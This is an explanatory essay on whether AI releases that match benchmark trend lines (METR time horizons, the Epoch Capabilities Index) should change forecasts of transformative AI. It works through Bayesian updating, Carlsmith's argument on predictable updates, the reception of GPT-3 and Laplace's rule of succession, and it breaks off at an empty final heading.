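# Whether AI releases that match existing trend lines should change forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

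## Timeline forecasts, trend lines and what counts as on trend

Transformative AI means AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters estimate when it will arrive from what they can already observe, especially the test scores of successive AI models. They fit a curve, called a trend line, to those scores by release date and extend it into the future. They disagree on whether a new model that scores close to the trend line should change anyone's forecast.

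GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, looked exceptional on some tests but ordinary on a broader measure. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, although the ARC-AGI-3 score dropped to 62.7% on the neutral version of the testing software. The broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model. A line Epoch fitted to models released up to June predicted a score of 165.3 on Astra's release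 date. Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Arrival dates and years remaining

A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. Most people quote only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The median depends heavily on the stated level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, cites a large survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. In the same survey, the median was 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines.

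The arrival date is easily confused with the number of years remaining. Someone who in October 2025 put the median arrival at October 2035 had ten years to go. If they give the same date a year later, they have nine, even if nothing about AI has surprised them. Someone who says "ten years away" every autumn pushes the date back by a year each time. The survey medians moved earlier instead. The 2047 figure was 13 years earlier than the figure from the survey one year before, so the time remaining shrank by 14 years, 13 from a change of mind and one from the passage of time.

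A forecaster's median date also moves later as time passes without arrival, unless new evidence offsets the wait. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to arrival by the end of 2026 and 50% to arrival by the end of 2032. If 2026 ends without it, the forecaster has to drop the first 10 points and scale the remaining 90 up to 100. The chance of arrival by the end of 2032 is now 40/90, or 44%, so the median moves somewhat later. A forecaster who still has a median of 2032 after that year has, in effect, found evidence during it that arrival will come sooner than previously expected.

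### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Each model then gets six runs at every task, with tools, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

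P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put h at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729. The 320 minutes refers to how long tasks take people; AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are also self-contained, have clear scoring rules and need little background knowledge of a project, so the figure does not mean that the model can do half of what an employee does in five hours. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which a model's results can differ widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the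 rest. The measure is weakest for long tasks, because METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

The same release gives 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023. On an ordinary axis tall enough to show 320 minutes, that point would sit on the floor together with everything before it. METR uses a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, and six and a half doublings separate the two models. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points fall on a straight line:

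log₂ h(date) = log₂ h(start) + (days since start) / (doubling time)

METR prefers this exponential form because it fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line on an ordinary axis or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one it can't estimate the ceiling.

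The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. Poleg gives newer values, charting METR's results file with models up to April 2026. METR had corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates in March 2026.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, METR, January 2026 | Growth in a year at that pace | Newer doubling time, Poleg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | about 188 days |
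| Since 2023 | 130.8 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9-fold | about 129 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | not given |

Forecasters disagree about which row to call the trend. METR's task suite is also running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so forecasters have to rely more on the ECI for the strongest recent models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

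No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because a test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and every earlier model would have scored zero on a test built for the 2026 models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by placing many benchmarks on a single scale. It uses a statistical model that assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, and estimates all of them together from the whole table of results. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different papers. Two AI models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each of them.

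The resulting number has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A high score does not mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two then at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

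The best ECI scores rise in a roughly straight line, without a logarithmic axis. Epoch AI puts the slope at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models, released before and alongside them, improved by 6 points a year. At the faster pace, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equals about 17 months of progress.

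Both yardsticks can be used to measure the level and the rate of progress. The level is how capable the best model is at a given date. The rate is how fast the level rises, which is the slope of the line; with METR's measure, a shorter doubling time means a higher rate. A temporary change in the rate can permanently change the level. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January release, describes a case in which the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven months. Horizons are then about ten times longer than they would have been without the fast period, a gain equal to about two years of progress at the old pace. An on-trend release raises the level by about the amount the line implied and gives no sign that the rate has changed.

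### Testing whether a release is on trend

Almost any release can look on trend after the fact, because including its score when fitting the trend line pulls the line towards it. In a fair test, the forecaster fits the line only to earlier models, states the range of scores expected for the new model's release date, and only then looks at its score. The model is on trend if its score falls within that range.

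Epoch's line for reasoning models allows this test for Astra. The line is fitted to 13 models, each the top scorer at its release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. To get a range, Epoch refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the data, which captures the uncertainty in the scores, and then adds the scatter of models around the line. For 3 September 2026, the 90% range was 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's 166 is well inside it, less than a point from the centre. The comparison is slightly rough because scores shift between editions of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had 161.1 in the data behind the line and 162 in Lee's comparison, but a shift of that size would not put Astra outside the range.

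The range is wide, though. Its upper end is 5.5 points above the centre, so a model nearly five months ahead of schedule would still have counted as on trend. METR's measure is no more precise. A METR researcher who helped to develop it estimates that the error is usually a factor of about two in each direction, and larger for recent models. A factor of two is one doubling, or a little over four months on the fit that starts in 2023. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since the same tasks raise or lower every model's result, but the researcher still sees little reason to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. "On trend" therefore means that nobody can detect a departure from the line, and a modest acceleration could stay within the range for several releases.

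Anyone who checks the trend line only when a new record arrives will also notice an acceleration sooner than a stall. Epoch's range applies to the next model that sets a record. The best score in its data was Claude Fable 5's 162.5, which was already above the bottom of the range for 3 September, so any model that set a record that day would have cleared the lower limit. A slowdown would have shown up as an absence of records. If no model had beaten Fable 5, its score would have fallen below the range around 17 September.

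### How evidence changes a forecast

Whether a release that passes the test should move a timeline is a question about probabilities, and Bayes' rule governs the answer. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence was if the hypothesis is true, and divided by how likely the evidence was overall. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

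P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The prior, P(H), is the probability the forecaster assigned to H before the release, and the update is the change from P(H) to P(H | E). Evidence that is equally likely whether or not H is true produces no update, however impressive it looks.

A second rule, conservation of expected evidence, follows from the first. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. A forecaster who breaks this rule expects, on average, to revise their probability in a particular direction, and could already have done so.

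Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to transformative AI by 2035 and is waiting for the next leading model, which will land either on trend or below it. She thinks an on-trend result has a 95% chance if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 and a 70% chance if it won't. She therefore expects an on-trend result with probability 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.80. If the model is on trend, Bayes' rule raises her forecast from 40% to 0.38/0.80, or 47.5%. If it falls short, her forecast drops to 0.02/0.20, or 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts must average to her original 40%, and they do (0.80 × 47.5% + 0.20 × 10% = 40%).

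An on-trend release, the likely outcome, raises her forecast by 7.5 points, while a miss lowers it by 30. If a miss would lower her forecast, an on-trend release must raise it, unless she was already certain the release would be on trend. The increase may still be very small. If she had been 99% sure of an on-trend release, and a miss would still have lowered her forecast by 30 points, an on-trend release would have raised it by only 0.3 points.

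Some forecasters hold that an on-trend release should not change a forecast, because anyone who used the trend line to set a date already expected it. Others reply that the trend might have broken, so each release that continues it is evidence that it will go on. A third group says the right update depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand, since the same release can confirm one person's expectations and contradict another's. Some care more about the level of capability reached, because a model can be exactly on trend and still be the first that is good enough to take over a large part of AI research.

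## The view that an on-trend release should change nothing

The case for leaving a forecast unchanged after an on-trend release is strongest when the forecast comes from extending one trend line to one threshold, because a new point on the line doesn't change the date when the line crosses the threshold.

### When a trend line reaches a threshold

Suppose a forecaster expects AI systems to take over much of AI research once the best time horizon reaches some threshold H\*. If the horizon is H0 on date t0 and doubles every D months, the line reaches the threshold at

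t\* = t0 + D × log₂(H\*/H0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and D is the time each one takes. The best model of February 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the threshold is 167 hours, which is one month of a 2,000-hour working year, the horizon must double another 3.8 times. At four months per doubling, that takes 15.2 months, so the trend line reaches the threshold in May 2027.

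Now suppose a developer releases a model with a 24-hour horizon four months later, in June 2026. Repeating the calculation from there leaves 2.8 doublings, which take 11.2 months, so the forecast is still May 2027. The same is true of any model on the trend line. After s months, an on-trend model has a horizon of H0 × 2^(s/D), which leaves s/D fewer doublings. At D months per doubling, the remaining wait is s months shorter, so the forecast date stays the same.

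A model off the trend line moves the date by D months for every doubling above or below the expected score. A 48-hour model in June would have brought the date forward to January 2027, and another 12-hour model would have pushed it back to September. The forecaster might hesitate to make either change, since the error in a measured horizon is about one doubling in each direction. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are shorter and so give later dates for the same threshold, but an on-trend release does not change those dates either.

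All of this assumes that the doubling time, D, is known. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives a D of seven months, which would put the crossing in spring 2028. *METR Time Horizons* gives 3.5 months, which would put it in March 2027. A forecaster who is unsure which pace will last can learn from a release that fits one better than the other, and she may also reconsider the threshold.

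### The reaction to GPT-4

If on-trend releases provide so little new information, people's strong reactions to them are odd. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to explain these reactions in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023), written after the release of GPT-4. People tried the model and found it much better than earlier ones, and many began to worry about an AI catastrophe for the first time. Experts signed public letters, and some quit their jobs.

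Carlsmith is interested in people whose stated beliefs had already allowed for GPT-4, including himself. He does not fault people who had expected less of it. He knew the scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers add computing power and data, and he had no theory of why the improvement would stop. He was still surprised, at a gut level, when he used the new models.

The same thing happened to Carlsmith that April, when researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such characters were coming and he had not doubted it.

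He recommends predicting the later reaction and using it in today's estimate. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". In the abstract, they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. Faced with an actual scary-smart model, they would say 50%. If they trust that reaction, their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. The release of a scary-smart GPT-6 would then raise their estimate from 42% to 50%, rather than from 18% to 50%.

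Adjusting an estimate now to match an expected later reaction makes sense only if that reaction deserves trust. People who are afraid of flying know that a crash will seem likely once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He once published a 5% estimate for catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of advanced, agentic AI by then. Together, these figures implied that if such systems arrived, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. He did not expect to be so calm, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe.

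Carlsmith writes about risk, so applying his argument to timelines is a further step. A forecaster would make the parallel mistake if she predicted in 2025 that horizons would double every four months, kept a median of 2045 for transformative AI, and then cut it to 2035 when the 2026 models matched her prediction. Her mistake would be failing to work out beforehand what those scores would mean for her date. The step to timelines is fairly safe in such a case, since test scores bear more directly on when AI will reach a given level than on how dangerous it will be.

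### Limits on predictable updates

Conservation of expected evidence limits how much people can expect their forecasts to move. For example, someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% probability cannot consistently believe she has a 20% chance of one day giving it 10%. If we recorded her probability when it first reached 10%, or her final probability if it never did, the recorded values would average at least 0.20 × 10%, or 2%, even if every other case ended at zero. They have to average 1%, her current probability, so her chance of ever reaching 10% can be no more than one in ten.

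The same reasoning works for any starting point. Someone with a probability of p has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k × p, because a larger chance would by itself push the average of their possible future estimates above p. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most one chance in 10,000 of ever raising it to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

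The limit is tighter still for a result the forecaster thought likely. In Bayes' rule, P(E | H) cannot exceed one, so

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Carlsmith imagines a GPT-6 that is right on trend. Anyone who gave more than even odds to a model at least that good can, at most, double their estimate on seeing it. For a forecaster who gives 40% to transformative AI by 2035, the ceiling depends on how firmly she expected the on-trend result:

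| Probability she gave to an on-trend release | Highest forecast possible after it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 42.1% |
| 99% | 40.4% |

The view that nothing should change is nearly right in the last two rows, whatever the forecaster thinks the release means, but it could be badly wrong in the first.

Carlsmith warns against using these limits to defend an old number. By his own rule, he should have given less than a 50% chance to his 5% estimate doubling, and he is not sure the evidence since then was strong enough to justify the increase. He allows that the first figure may have been wrong, in which case the right thing is to say so and change it. So an on-trend release should leave a forecast unchanged only if the forecaster had thought it through. If she hadn't, the release may make her notice a mistake, and going back to her old number would restore it.

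### Trusting the line in advance

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero, thinks most people still don't take the trend line seriously. He published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* on his blog on 27 September 2025, in response to claims that AI progress had stalled. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that he compared those claims with the early weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated the pandemic as remote although the growth in cases already implied its scale. People who compared chatbots by talking to them noticed little change from one release to the next, while test scores kept rising.

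His evidence came from METR's time horizons and GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in which graders compare the work of models and professionals without knowing which is which. He extended the trends and expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and at least one model to match experts in many industries before the end of that year.

The crossing-date formula gives a rough check on the first of these dates. The best models of the time had horizons of a little over two hours, about two doublings short of eight. At seven months per doubling, they would reach eight hours in autumn 2026, so Schrittwieser had allowed for a somewhat faster pace. This was reasonable, because the newest models had scored above the seven-month line. Anyone who adopted his date would have had no reason to revise it if a model arrived on schedule. But the horizon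 had already passed eight hours by February 2026, early enough to give even people who ignore on-trend results a reason to revise. The eight-hour figure applies to tidy tasks, which average about 3 on a 16-point scale of messiness, according to PPC Land, compared with 7 or 8 for ordinary software work.

Forecasters in other fields have also predicted too early that a trend would level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes countries where birth rates kept falling at a constant pace while successive United Nations projections showed them levelling off, and a similar series of forecasts for solar power. These cases were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often trends level off. They do show that a feeling that a trend has gone on long enough is poor evidence that it will stop.

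*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, gives a more recent example. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had argued in a preprint that METR's exponential was really an S-curve about to level off. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the exponential, and the Foundation considers the preprint effectively debunked. That is too strong, since a curve about to level off can rise for one more release. The example also undermines the view it seems to support, that on-trend releases should change nothing. If such releases count against a predicted plateau, they are evidence, and anyone who had given the plateau some weight should now give it less.

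### Evidence that was expected but not certain

Carlsmith concedes that people can still learn from something they expected to see if they weren't certain of seeing it. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains why a forecaster who expects some evidence has not already made the whole update. In his example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Good news for Macron, which is more likely than bad news, raises the forecast to 63%, and bad news lowers it to 54%. Because the 60% accounts only for good news being likely, the forecast still rises when the good news arrives.

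The same correction applies to the crossing date. Suppose the forecaster gives 90% to the line that doubles every four months, and 10% to a slower one that doubles every year and reaches 167 hours in late 2029. Her median date is May 2027, but the slow line makes her average date later, in August. On the slow line, the June model should have scored about 15 hours. If METR's measurements have a 95% chance of falling within the usual factor of two, a measured 24 hours is roughly 2.4 times as likely on the fast line as on the slow one. The probability of the slow line then drops from 10% to a little over 4%, which makes her average date less than two months earlier and leaves her median in May 2027.

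A forecaster who quotes only a median could therefore truthfully report no change, even though the chance of a long delay had more than halved. Lewis expects that when a forecast has a long tail on one side, its average will usually move slowly towards the most likely outcome and occasionally jump far out along the tail.

Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace in which a risk estimate rises in the same predictable way. A boat is heading down a river, and its passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill him, so he puts his chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign saying so after the first mile. Most likely he will see no sign, and his estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position. Each on-trend release makes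 the technology seem more likely to arrive, which raises their estimate of the risk a little but would not explain a jump to 50%.

An uncertain forecaster can correctly leave her whole forecast unchanged after an on-trend release in one situation, when the possible surprises above and below the trend cancel out. If a result below trend were the only alternative, an on-trend result would have to raise her forecast, but a model can also land above the trend. Suppose she gives 40% to transformative AI by 2035 and would move to 50% after a result above trend and to 30% after one below, with a 15% chance of each. These shifts are equally large and equally likely, so an on-trend result has to leave her at 40%.

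*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, an October 2023 post that follows Carlsmith's advice, has roughly this form. Its author expected Gemini, Google's forthcoming model, to be about as good as GPT-4. A much better Gemini would have made the author slightly more confident in short timelines, and a much worse one would have been slight evidence for longer ones. The post lists no change for a Gemini that performed as expected, which is consistent if the two surprises were about equally likely.

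The balance is easy to upset, though. The forecaster might think there is a 20% chance of a result above trend, which would raise her forecast to 60%, and a 10% chance of one below trend, which would lower it to 30%. An on-trend release would then have to lower her forecast to about 36%, because the acceleration she had given some weight to did not appear.

### The dispute over updating all the way

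Some people think a long series of small updates in one direction is itself a mistake. Lewis quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who describes the life of a slightly better reasoner as watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". On this view, a forecaster whose median date moves earlier with every release should work out where it is heading and adopt that date immediately. Later on-trend releases would then not change her forecast.

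Forecasters argued over one such case in May 2022, after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could handle language and play games. Predictions on the site Metaculus of when general AI would arrive moved sharply earlier. In the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that the predictions should have moved before Gato's release, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

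David Johnston, who had a forecast on the question, replied that Gato was news to him. He had thought a single system with these abilities was feasible but doubted that anyone would bother to build it, so the date in the question might come long after such a system became possible. After Gato, he no longer had that doubt and moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. Kokotajlo may well have been right that the technology was no surprise, but the Metaculus question also depended on what developers would choose to do, which could not be determined from published components.

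*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* defends small updates more generally. It considers someone who expects an AI catastrophe unless researchers first work out how to make AI safe, which they could do at any time. Each month without a solution slightly raises this person's probability of catastrophe, and a solution would lower it sharply. The many likely small rises balance the one unlikely large fall, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

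A trend line can produce the same pattern. Suppose transformative AI will arrive by 2035 if the trend survives ten more releases and won't if it breaks, and each release has a 95% chance of continuing it. The forecast starts at 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The first on-trend release raises it to 63%, the second to 66% and the third to 70%. An observer could predict the direction every time and would still be wrong to tell the forecaster to jump to 100%, because each release has a 5% chance of reducing the forecast to zero.

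The post accepts that a jump in a forecast is sometimes correct. If a person's doubts rest on one specific obstacle, they should drop those doubts once a model overcomes it. A commenter whose median forecast moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035 describes a mixture of both patterns. The commenter had still seen about a 30% chance that the trend in language modelling would stop, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 provided new evidence by continuing it. The commenter's last specific obstacle was mathematics, which the language model Minerva turned out to be good at.

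Another reply to the post points out that someone who updates steadily may already have updated too far. If several people announce in turn that they believe something, and all rely on the same evidence, a listener who updates a little each time will count that evidence repeatedly and should then partly reverse the change. People who follow AI releases can easily make this mistake, because one new model produces many benchmark scores, and each may look like a separate confirmation of the trend.

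We therefore can't tell from a series of small moves, or from who moved first, whether a forecaster was slow, right or too eager. Lewis imagines ten events to which the crowd correctly gives 90%, and a rival who gives each of them 99%. Nine times out of ten the crowd moves towards the rival, who looks far-sighted. But the rival has a worse Brier score, a measure of forecasting error on which lower is better, at 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180. To tell the two apart, Lewis would compare stated probabilities with outcomes over many questions, but the arrival of transformative AI is only one question.

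Conservation of expected evidence also determines how much a forecast should be expected to move in total. For a forecaster who starts at probability p, the expected sum of the squared changes until the question is settled is p × (1 − p). From 50%, that is 0.25. A change of one percentage point contributes 0.0001, so a forecaster who moves one point at a time should expect about 2,500 moves. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* concludes that one-point changes in most weeks can be rational, though it advises against trying to produce them. The changes need not come from on-trend releases, but a forecaster who stays at 50% through every such release has to expect larger moves from other news, such as a break in the trend.

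## The view that each continuation of a trend is evidence

Anyone who doubted that a trend would continue learns something when it does. When OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, people disagreed about how much they had learned. GPT-3 was a language model with nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times larger, and it predicted text about as well as OpenAI had forecast from smaller models.

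### The reception of GPT-3

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called the GPT-3 paper disappointing almost immediately, describing the model as "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and other groups had already built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 had been important because it showed the power of much larger models when people didn't know about it, whereas by 2020 everyone did.

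Daniel Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had predicted in the GPT-2 paper that larger models would be more capable and more general, and had now confirmed it. nostalgebraist didn't dispute this but said he would have expected the improvement anyway, by extrapolating from the earlier models' results. Another commenter objected that this amounted to predicting that the trend would continue without saying where it might flatten.

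One commenter said the paper had made them about 90% confident, up from about 60%, that developers could keep improving language models by enlarging them. Their probability that some sort of transformative AI was less than five years away rose from about 20% to 30%. The first change can explain the second, assuming transformative AI could come that soon only if scaling worked. The earlier estimates then imply a one-in-three chance of it if scaling worked (20/60), and a third of 90% is 30%. On that reading, the commenter's timeline moved only because the trend now looked less likely to break. Transformative AI had not arrived by mid-2025, which is consistent with a 30% forecast.

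The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the main finding from GPT-3 was the absence of diminishing returns. The models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had suggested to him that returns were starting to diminish, and he thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and still improved at the forecast rate. Its training had cost only about $5 million, so he concluded that developers could afford models with trillions of parameters and would find them useful. Several of the intermediate models that had made Gwern doubt the trend were ones nostalgebraist would have used to extend it.

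The trend had clearly held for predicting text, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it held for tests of specific language skills. nostalgebraist pointed to tests on which the gains from making models larger had mostly flattened out before 175 billion parameters. A critic listed eight tests on which scores had suddenly jumped or begun to climb faster as models grew, but nostalgebraist thought much of this was noise.

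In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalled that within six months of the paper, researchers who had scoffed at it were saying they had predicted it all along. By 2022, he wrote, they found it boringly obvious that larger models do better. nostalgebraist, also looking back, still endorsed most of his original criticisms, but conceded that he had wrongly treated it as settled that large models of this kind behave like small ones. He also granted that it was valuable to know what happens at such a scale, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel."

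The dispute resumed in a comment thread in late 2021. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who wrote questions for Metaculus, had charted scores on Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction, and found that GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of the trend. He argued that a competent observer in 2018 could have predicted roughly that result by extending the line. Gwern replied that GPT-3 mattered because it showed the trend continuing after almost everyone had dismissed simple scaling. He asked who had actually made the prediction in 2018, and Barnett could not name anyone who had predicted GPT-3's specific abilities.

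Gwern did not take the trend line for granted, since he saw progress as a stack of S-curves, each produced by a new technique that improves quickly and then levels off. Programs that played Go by tree search alone had stalled well short of the human champions, and the line would have ended there without a new technique. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, partly agreed. He thought the interesting claim about GPT-3 was that scaling trends would continue, where pessimists had expected them to break "based on weak arguments." But he thought the evidence that established this claim was the graphs Gwern disparaged. Gwern also complained that such scores do not show what a model will be able to do, but that complaint is about the level reached.

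In Barnett's chart, GPT-3's performance matched the trend for model size but came one or two years earlier than the trend over time predicted. A forecaster could therefore learn from GPT-3 both that larger models still performed better and that a developer was willing to pay for one sooner than past progress implied.

### The coin example

Gwern's point applies to any trend. A forecaster who thinks a trend might break before 2030 must raise the probability that it lasts until 2030 each time it passes a test it could have failed. A post on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 80% of the time, where heads stands for a new model that follows the scaling laws. The chance of three heads in a row is 0.8³, or 51.2%. After the first toss lands heads, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%, because only two more are needed. The post concludes that if a new model is better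 than the last and your timeline doesn't get shorter, your timeline was probably inaccurate either before or after the release.

The coin analogy supports a somewhat weaker claim. A model can be better than the last and still fall short of the trend, which would count as tails. Someone also replied that a coin flip has only two outcomes, while a release can be worse than expected, as expected or better than expected, so a release that matches expectations need not change anyone's forecast.

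As with Gemini, that is true only if the possible surprises above and below the trend cancel out. If there is a 10% chance of a break that would rule out transformative AI by some date, and a 10% chance of a jump that would make it certain, an on-trend release raises a forecast from 64% to 67.5% but lowers one from 30% to 25%. The lower forecast falls because a third of it came from the chance of a jump, which didn't happen.

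Progress sometimes jumps above the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress, apparently because of reasoning models. The coin is therefore a good model for someone who mainly doubts that progress will continue, but a poor one for someone whose forecast depends on progress speeding up.

The post's author answered the objection by listing three possible effects of a new result on a forecast. The forecaster may have been certain of the result and learned nothing, which suggests overconfidence. The result may happen to leave the forecast unchanged, which would take extraordinary luck if it kept happening. Or the forecast may change, which the author thought most likely. The author is right that a forecast would need luck to keep staying exactly the same, but it wouldn't need luck to change by less than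 a percentage point, and few people state their timelines that precisely. The argument also doesn't show that the change must be towards an earlier date.

Another reader observed that some forecasts are conditional. Someone who estimates what will happen once AI reaches a certain level may learn nothing about those effects from a model still below it, although she may revise her estimate of when AI will reach that level.

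### Laplace's rule of succession

The coin in the example has a known bias, so a toss provides no new information about it. The chance of heads on the next toss is still 80%, and the chance of three heads rises only because one of the three tosses has already landed heads. But nobody knows how likely an AI trend is to last another year, so forecasters have to estimate this partly from how long it has already lasted.

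Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. After n successes in n trials, as the philosopher of science John Norton states it,

P(next success) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

A trend that has held at six yearly checks has a 7/8 chance of holding at the next. The chance for the check after that rises 1.4 points to 8/9 if the trend holds, and falls almost ten points to 7/9 if it fails.

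| Yearly checks passed so far | Chance of passing the next check | Rise in that chance after one more pass | Chance of lasting three more years | Chance of lasting to the same date after one more pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 8.3 points | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 1.4 points | 70% | 80% |
| 20 | 95.5% | 0.2 points | 87.5% | 91.7% |

The 1.4 points are only the increase in the forecaster's confidence that the trend will hold at its next check. If she is forecasting whether the trend will last until a fixed date three years away, one more good year raises her estimate from 70% to 80%. About eight of those ten points come from having one less year to get through, and about two come from her greater trust in the trend. This gain also shrinks as the record gets longer, but more slowly than the gain for the next check.

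These figures depend on what the rule assumes. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains that the rule treats every possible rate of success as equally plausible before the first trial. Laplace used it to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, given 5,000 years of sunrises. He added that the odds should be far higher for anyone who understood why the sun rises. AI forecasters also know something about causes, such as how many data centres developers are building, but the rule does not use this information.

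*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* questions the rule's assumption that a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 is no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, since many processes rarely succeed. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that the rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first period, which usually makes unprecedented events look too likely. If the event is the first break in a trend, the rule makes that break look too likely and overstates the evidence from another year without one.

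The estimate also depends on how often the trend is checked. With yearly checks, a new trend has a 50% chance of surviving its first year. With monthly checks, that 50% applies to the first month, and the chance of surviving the year falls to one in 13. Once a trend has lasted six years, the interval matters little, since the chance of surviving another year is 87.5% with yearly checks and 85.9% with monthly ones. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) offers a correction for this dependence on the interval.

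A more serious problem with applying the rule to AI is that it assumes the underlying chance of success stays the same from year to year. If each doubling takes more money, chips and electricity than the last, the trend may become more likely to break as it goes on. A long record would then make the forecaster too confident that the trend will continue.

### How long exponential trends last

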